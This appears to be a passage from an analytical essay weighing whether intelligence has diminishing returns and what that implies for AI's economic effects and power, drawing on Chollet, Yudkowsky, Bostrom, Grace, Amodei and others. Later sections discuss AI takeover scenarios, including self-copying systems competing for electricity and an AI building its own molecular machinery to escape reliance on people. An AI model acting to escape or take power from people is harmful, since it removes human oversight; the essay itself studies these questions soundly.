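Comparing industries provides weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries that reported one percentage point more time saved had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. Saving 1 per cent of working hours should also raise output per hour by only about 1 per cent, not 2.7, so these industries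 probably had other advantages.

AI also adds to growth before anyone uses it, because building data centres counts as output. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that American investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 16.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and that growth would have been much weaker without AI. This spending reflects what investors expect from AI, and it would have raised output in the same way even if the data centres had later proved useless.

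### Early averages and the electric motor

The time savings and pay records measure the average return at the current level of use, in firms that have barely changed how they work. They don't show what AI will add once firms adapt. They show even less about AI that is smarter than any person, since the chatbots of 2024 mostly did work that a competent colleague could have done.

Electricity took decades to raise factory productivity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories didn't surge until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same overhead shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings.

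Byrne and colleagues note that electrification eventually led to a decade of unusually fast productivity growth, followed by a slowdown and another rise. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar puzzle with computers. The world IT market was growing almost twice as fast as the world economy, but measured productivity growth stayed slow.

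Economists call one version of this pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose AI saves a firm 3 per cent of its working hours, but the firm spends those hours training staff and redesigning its procedures. Its measured productivity doesn't change. If the firm finishes this work after two years, the 3 per cent then appears in the statistics, along with any gains from the new procedures.

People can use the comparison with electrification to excuse any disappointing result, since a technology that never becomes useful also begins with a lot of spending and no measurable gain. A better test is whether the firms that adapt first outperform the others. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided both training and their own chatbot, 93 per cent of workers had used chatbots, but pay and employment changed no more than at other workplaces. That is some evidence against large hidden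 gains, although two years is short compared with the four decades electrification took.

### What growth statistics leave out

Growth statistics measure what people and governments pay for. If a free chatbot explains a child's homework or correctly tells someone that a rash is harmless, the statistics don't count the benefit. Measured output may even fall, because the family pays for one less lesson or doctor's visit. The St. Louis Fed article points out that workers may also use the time they save to rest, which makes them better off without raising output.

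Falling prices also make progress hard to measure. If thinking became very plentiful, it could become cheap, as water is. Statisticians try to separate falling prices from falling output, but this is hard even for physical goods. Byrne and colleagues describe a Federal Reserve index in which microprocessor prices fell by 36 per cent a year between 2006 and 2011. The official index fell much more slowly and had almost stopped falling by 2012. A slower measured fall in price means that less progress appears in the statistics.

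Economic statistics are worst at measuring power over opponents. National accounts value most government services at what they cost, so a wartime codebreaker's measured contribution to output is their salary, whether or not breaking the code helps win a battle. The United States spent about $2 billion on building the first atomic bombs, less than 1 per cent of its output in 1945. An AI that gave one government a decisive military advantage, or helped a party win elections, might hardly affect measured growth.

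### More minds, shared know-how and complicated patterns

Smith accepts that individual human minds may already be near the point of diminishing returns, but gives three reasons why AI could still matter a great deal. The first is that firms can multiply machine minds, which he compares to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. Each person could eventually direct many intelligent machines, including robots for physical work. The gains would still depend on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of materials, permissions and experiments.

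His second reason is that AI could gather practical know-how scattered among many workers, as in the earlier example of refining rare earths. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does this, because each employee knows different tricks and may not notice using them. If AI could collect such tricks, weaker firms could catch up.

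This could raise output a lot without any new discovery. Suppose half of an industry's workers each produce 100 units an hour and the other half, at weaker firms, produce 60, for an average of 80. If the weaker firms closed half the gap, the average would rise to 90, an increase of 12.5 per cent. These gains would stop once the weaker firms had caught up, and Smith notes that leading firms might innovate less if rivals could copy them easily. He also expects AI to help the leading firms improve faster.

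Third, AI could use the "cloud laws" mentioned earlier, patterns too complicated for people to understand. Smith suggests that the behaviour of plasma or turbulent air might follow them too. A large team may not be able to find them either, because its members have to simplify what they know to explain it to one another.

Smith attributes this advantage to a computer's memory and speed rather than to raw intelligence. But by the definition given earlier, a mind that draws better conclusions from the same information in the same time is more intelligent, whatever the cause. If these patterns are common, people are still far from the best possible performance in some fields. That would undermine the assumption that human ability is near its limit. The other two reasons could hold even if that assumption is true.

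## How arguments about AI power move between the two claims

Writers often use evidence of diminishing returns to argue that AI will have little power, and use what intelligence has already achieved to argue that AI will have a great deal of power. Both arguments need a further premise, such as one about how close people are to the limit of what intelligence can achieve, or about whether a result for one mind also holds for a million minds. Some writers state and defend this premise, but many leave it out.

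### From diminishing returns to limited power

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated. More computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. But most decisions concern things like societies, markets and the weather, whose future stays uncertain no matter how much anyone thinks about it. Extra reasoning about them brings diminishing returns because reliable information runs out. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when. Heylighen concludes that computation alone is unlikely to give a machine the "near-omniscient power" assumed in scenarios of human extinction.

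This is a convincing argument against near-omniscience, but a machine could be very powerful without being nearly omniscient. A burglar only needs to predict that one house will be empty on one night, not everything that will happen on the street.

The conclusion also depends on how abilities combine. Suppose power depends on ten abilities, and better reasoning improves eight of them by only 1 per cent but makes the other two ten times as good. If the weakest ability sets the limit, power rises by 1 per cent. If power is the average of the ten, it becomes 2.8 times as great, and if the abilities multiply one another, it becomes about 108 times as great. Diminishing returns on most kinds of decision are therefore compatible with either a tiny or an enormous total return.

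Heylighen thinks computing power helps a lot with coding, and skill at coding can bring power over many other things. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain much greater control of it. The system also drafted repairs, but an attacker with the same skill might need only one flaw. To show that diminishing returns will keep AI weak, we would have to show either that better reasoning adds little on each of the main routes to power, such as breaking into computers, designing weapons and persuading voters, or that some shortage blocks them all.

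Heylighen also argues from the number of possible plans. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. Removing every possible obstacle to a goal in the real world would be harder still, since the obstacles include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and burrowing rodents. So no machine can find the best plan by checking all of them. But chess programs beat every human player after examining a minute fraction of the possible games, because people's plans are also imperfect and a machine doesn't need a perfect plan to defeat them.

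Most of Heylighen's case against an AI takeover concerns motives, which don't depend on the returns to intelligence. Heylighen argues that language models have no built-in drive to survive, and that they absorb human values from the same texts that give them knowledge. But Heylighen doesn't conclude that AI will always be safe. If AI systems could copy themselves with variations, natural selection would favour the ones that spread best, and they might compete with people for electricity. Heylighen thinks their intelligence and ability to adapt could make such systems far more dangerous than a computer virus, so even in this account intelligence could add a lot of power.

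### From a ceiling to little headroom

Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a nearly round ball rests on his definition of intelligence. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, he defined it in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unfamiliar tasks. In the post about the ball, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio compares the skill a learner gains with the experience it needed. It has a ceiling because nobody can learn more from ten examples than the examples contain.

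Chollet is right that such a ceiling exists, but people might still be far below it. A coin-tossing example from Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) shows how the distance can vary from problem to problem. For a coin that may be biased, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss, after M heads and N tails, at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). The table compares the rule's average squared error after about 200 tosses with the lowest error possible.

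| Sequence | Always say 50% | Laplace's rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.25 |
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 0.25 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |

The rule predicts the biased coin almost as well as possible. But it doesn't use the order of the tosses, so it can't learn the repeating pattern, whereas a person soon predicts every toss. A learner that seems nearly perfect on one kind of problem can therefore have a lot of room to improve on another.

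Chollet's 2017 essay cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI piece that the real world is full of regular patterns, so a method can do well on a very broad range of the problems that occur in it. Towell uses the same theorem against Chollet, arguing that evolution shaped people to handle problems with a few interacting parts, so they may be close to the best possible performance on those and far below it on others.

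Chollet thinks that people can make up for most of a machine's advantages in memory and speed by using tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 things, but its owner still has to think about a few at a time. People can keep about seven things in mind at once. Seven things form 21 pairs, while 500 form 124,750. Towell's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of many parts. Biologists had worked on this problem for decades.

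But people built AlphaFold and now use it as a tool, as we would expect from Chollet's argument. The example shows that much better performance is possible than a biologist can achieve without AlphaFold, but it gives little evidence of how far a biologist who uses AlphaFold could be surpassed.

Headroom in learning efficiency also differs from headroom in performance. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, became far better than any person by playing about 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played ten games a day for forty years would play about 146,000. By Chollet's definition, the program is probably less intelligent than the professional because it needed so much more experience, but it plays better. Even if no machine could learn more from each example than people do, a machine that learned from far more examples might perform far better.

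In the most general case, nobody can calculate how far people are from the ceiling on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical agent called AIXI, which sets that ceiling by getting the highest possible average score across all tasks that a computer could represent, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Programs can approximate it, but the most direct ones have sharply diminishing returns, because they need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

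Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability. They define superintelligence as AI that would outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would also have to finish at least ten times as fast.

Their reasons mostly concern speed, memory and the number of machines, rather than what a mind can conclude from given evidence. Machines can read several books in seconds, keep far more in working memory than people can, and make exact copies of themselves. If the computing cost of a fixed job falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1,000 in ten years. Chollet could accept all this, since he treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence. If so, a ceiling on his conversion ratio would not impose a low limit on what a large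 group of machines could achieve.

Chollet's ceiling would support a conclusion about power only if we had evidence that people with their present tools are close to the best possible performance on the tasks that bring power. The proofs about Fourier transforms and matrix multiplication give such evidence, but only for narrow tasks. Chollet's 2017 essay argues more broadly that the environment "puts a hard limit" on how useful software can be. Yudkowsky objects in the MIRI reply that a limit can be very high. He gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

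### From apes to machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines became much more intelligent than people, our fate might depend on them in the same way. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison in the MIRI reply to Chollet, who mocks the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control of their surroundings. Yudkowsky calls this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view.

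The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that at least one increase in ability was followed by an enormous gain in power. This refutes any argument that implies no mind could make such a gain. For example, Chollet argues that intelligence always depends on a body, a culture and an environment. As Yudkowsky points out, that is also true of chimpanzees, and it didn't prevent humans from becoming much more capable than chimpanzees.

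But a large past gain is compatible with a small future one, as on curve S. So the comparison needs a reason to think that people are still low on the curve, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky both offer such reasons.

Bostrom argues that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because the first species able to start one would do so before a more intelligent one could evolve. It would then be a coincidence if people were also close to the upper limit of intelligence. This argument makes it more likely that people are low on the curve, but it doesn't show how much more power greater intelligence would bring.

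Bostrom also points to hardware. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor performs about 2 billion steps a second. One firing and one processor step don't do the same amount of work, so a machine mind would not necessarily think ten million times as fast. But the comparison suggests that the brain's speed is limited by biology rather than physics.

Chollet argues, much as Grace does, that geniuses would have taken over the world if intelligence gave people great power. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that people are too alike for this to be much evidence. The cleverest chimpanzees never built a rocket, but that didn't show that no human could walk on the Moon. His main positive evidence is AlphaGo Zero. No person could have worked out Go alone and then beaten the best professionals, but the program did so in three days. This is strong evidence about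 games with fixed rules, where a machine can practise against itself, but weaker evidence about politics or medicine, where practice is slow and mistakes can do serious harm.

Yudkowsky accepts diminishing returns in the same MIRI text. He imagines speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold without letting them do new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that research might go only 50 times as fast. If every doubling of thinking speed increased the pace of research by the same percentage, that increase would be about 48 per cent. Returns would diminish considerably, but the total return would still be 50-fold.

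Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how much power five centuries of accumulated knowledge can give. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. Our technology would seem like magic to that person, even though people in 1517 had the same brains as people today. The example is therefore evidence about a cleverer mind only if that mind could accumulate knowledge much faster than people did.

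Several critics doubt that it could, or that the comparison with apes makes sense. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that draws on Henrich's work on culture, argues that data limits what we call intelligence in any kind of mind. If so, a machine's next step would depend on how much new data it could gather. Grace notes that some of the small differences between human and ape brains may have helped people communicate. She adds that researchers might not find an equally powerful improvement just as AI passes the human level.

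In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single scale that the comparison seems to need. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, and sometimes to make surprising mistakes even where it is usually brilliant. Such an AI wouldn't simply be as far above us as we are above apes. It could still be dangerous if its strengths happened to be in areas where it could do harm, but we would have to check each ability separately.

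The comparison would be much stronger if machines that outperformed people at some broad activity, such as engineering or running companies, gained far more control than people with the same resources.

### From one mind to a million

In Grace's essay, Alice, the stone-age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an ordinary American of today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Alice is cleverer, but Bob has inherited the discoveries of a vast number of people, along with banks, shops and the internet. Grace concludes that a machine with the intelligence of one human and nothing else would have almost no power.

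The same reasoning applies to inventing things. Grace points out that the project to build the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. If one machine did the work of ten of those people, adding it would increase the project's workforce by 0.01 per cent. A machine somewhat better than a person therefore shouldn't be able to build better weapons than a whole society.

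A large population of such machines could still be powerful. A million machines that each did the work of one person would have made the project's workforce eleven times as large. Grace thinks that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. In her view, how much thinking AI will add is an empirical question that the usual arguments about risk don't address.

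Extra copies help more with some tasks than with others. Grace imagines mathematics problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve level 9 but nobody can solve level 10, even by working together. A machine that solved level 10 would be only slightly better than the best person, but it would surpass all of humanity on that task. A small gain in quality can therefore be worth more than a million copies when success depends on the single best mind.

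Copies may also make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 independent advisers is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of them will almost always be right. If all 1,000 are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority may be right only 60 per cent of the time.

Machines, however, have a clear advantage in sharing knowledge. Genewein and colleagues note that identical systems can share their experience directly, including the changes learning makes to their internal settings. If a million copies each spent one hour learning something different and could combine what they learned, each would gain the equivalent of 114 years of experience. Genewein and colleagues caution that a recording of what another agent saw and did is sometimes not enough to learn from. Grace also concedes that machines have this advantage, and her best guess is that AI will easily outdo people at absorbing humanity's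 stored knowledge and at coordinating. Alice was weak because she lacked other people's discoveries, but AI systems start with many of them.

Grace has separate reasons for doubting that intelligence would win. Many tasks may have little room for improvement. For instance, she guesses that forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as useful. People will also have their own AI tools, and a person with good tools may be nearly as capable as an independent machine.

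Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy also bring power. If AI systems earn wages, the money will probably go to their owners. Grace adds that companies already have goals and abilities far beyond those of any one person, yet society mostly keeps them under control. But a company consists of people who can refuse to do something terrible, and a group of machines might not have that check.

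These points show that AI systems could be clever and numerous and still lack power, but only if people keep control of the other advantages, such as money and legal authority. Grace leaves open whether they will. She thinks human extinction from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to consider it overwhelmingly likely.

Rivalry can make even a small advantage in ability decisive. Grace notes that in a contest the value of doing better doesn't diminish as long as the opponent keeps competing, although both sides may end up no better off than before. Suppose two firms fight a series of small contests, each for one unit of money, until one firm is bankrupt, and the cleverer firm wins 55 per cent of them. If it starts with 1 unit and its rival has 10, it has only about a 20 per cent chance of bankrupting its rival. If it starts with 10 units and its rival has 100, its chance is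 about 87 per cent. The rival is ten times as rich in both cases, but in the second case the competition lasts long enough for a small advantage to overcome the difference in wealth. An AI with a slight edge might therefore lose one big confrontation but win a long competition, unless its rivals could copy its methods or change the rules.

### Diminishing returns with large effects

Amodei accepts diminishing returns but still expects enormous effects. He doesn't think very intelligent machines would transform the world within seconds or days, because experiments and construction take time. He also rejects the idea that better-than-human intelligence will add very little, which he says the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias have raised as a serious concern.

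Amodei lists five bottlenecks that could limit what intelligence achieves, and argues that intelligence can gradually find ways around some of them.

| Limiting factor | Example | What intelligence could do about it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Replace some animal experiments with faster laboratory methods |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Help build a bigger particle accelerator |
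| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Improve the trials, or make them less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

An argument that identifies what would have to change for returns to rise again is more informative than a general statement that returns diminish. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a way to edit genes, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers.

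How much this would speed up biology as a whole depends on the remaining work. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while everything else continues at its present pace. If the contributions of the two kinds of work add together, biology advances 5.5 times as fast. If each kind of work has to wait for the other, and each now takes up half of the total time, biology advances only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei thinks most other progress follows from the major discoveries, which would make the increase close to tenfold.

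Amodei offers suggestive evidence that researchers' ability is the main limit on discovery. The same few people often make several discoveries, and biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. But such delays could also mean that too few people were looking or that funders ignored promising ideas, and Amodei himself mentions the lack of support. More researchers of ordinary ability might have helped as much as cleverer ones.

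Amodei also uses diminishing returns to argue that AI that improves AI will have a smaller effect than people imagine. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks his other factors will eventually limit what the extra intelligence can do. This step from lower marginal returns to a smaller effect is reasonable because he says what causes the decline. But he doesn't estimate how long each limit would last, so we can't work out from his argument how much smaller the effect would be.

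Even so, Amodei doesn't take diminishing returns to mean that AI is safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says his "civilizational concerns" arise at the same level of AI, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

### Power from technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a more cautious view through a different argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* defines power as the ability to change one's environment, and argues that people get theirs mainly from technology. Human biology has hardly changed since ancient times, but people can now alter the planet's climate. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools.

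On this view, a highly intelligent machine would have little power unless people gave it access to tools, money and authority, or it managed to take them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on limiting what AI systems may do than on limiting how intelligent they become. This argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns, since it would apply even if each improvement in intelligence added more to test scores than the last. It also doesn't imply that AI will have small effects on society. Genewein and colleagues summarise the "normal technology" view as predicting profound effects that are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and that happen slowly enough for societies to adapt.

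Yudkowsky's air conditioner example and Narayanan and Kapoor's example of ancient humans both show that people with the same brains can have vastly different amounts of power. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that technology matters more than intelligence, while Yudkowsky uses it to suggest how much a mind could gain by discovering things that people don't yet know. Both can be right, because better thinking is one way to get better technology.

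They differ on how much a machine could build without people's help. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can design proteins to order and use them to build its own molecular machinery. It would then hardly need the human economy. Until then, it would need laboratories, materials, and either someone willing to carry out its instructions or robots it could control. If developing the machinery took thousands of slow experiments, people would have many chances to notice and refuse. If it took only a few experiments that looked like ordinary research, limits on access would protect people much less.
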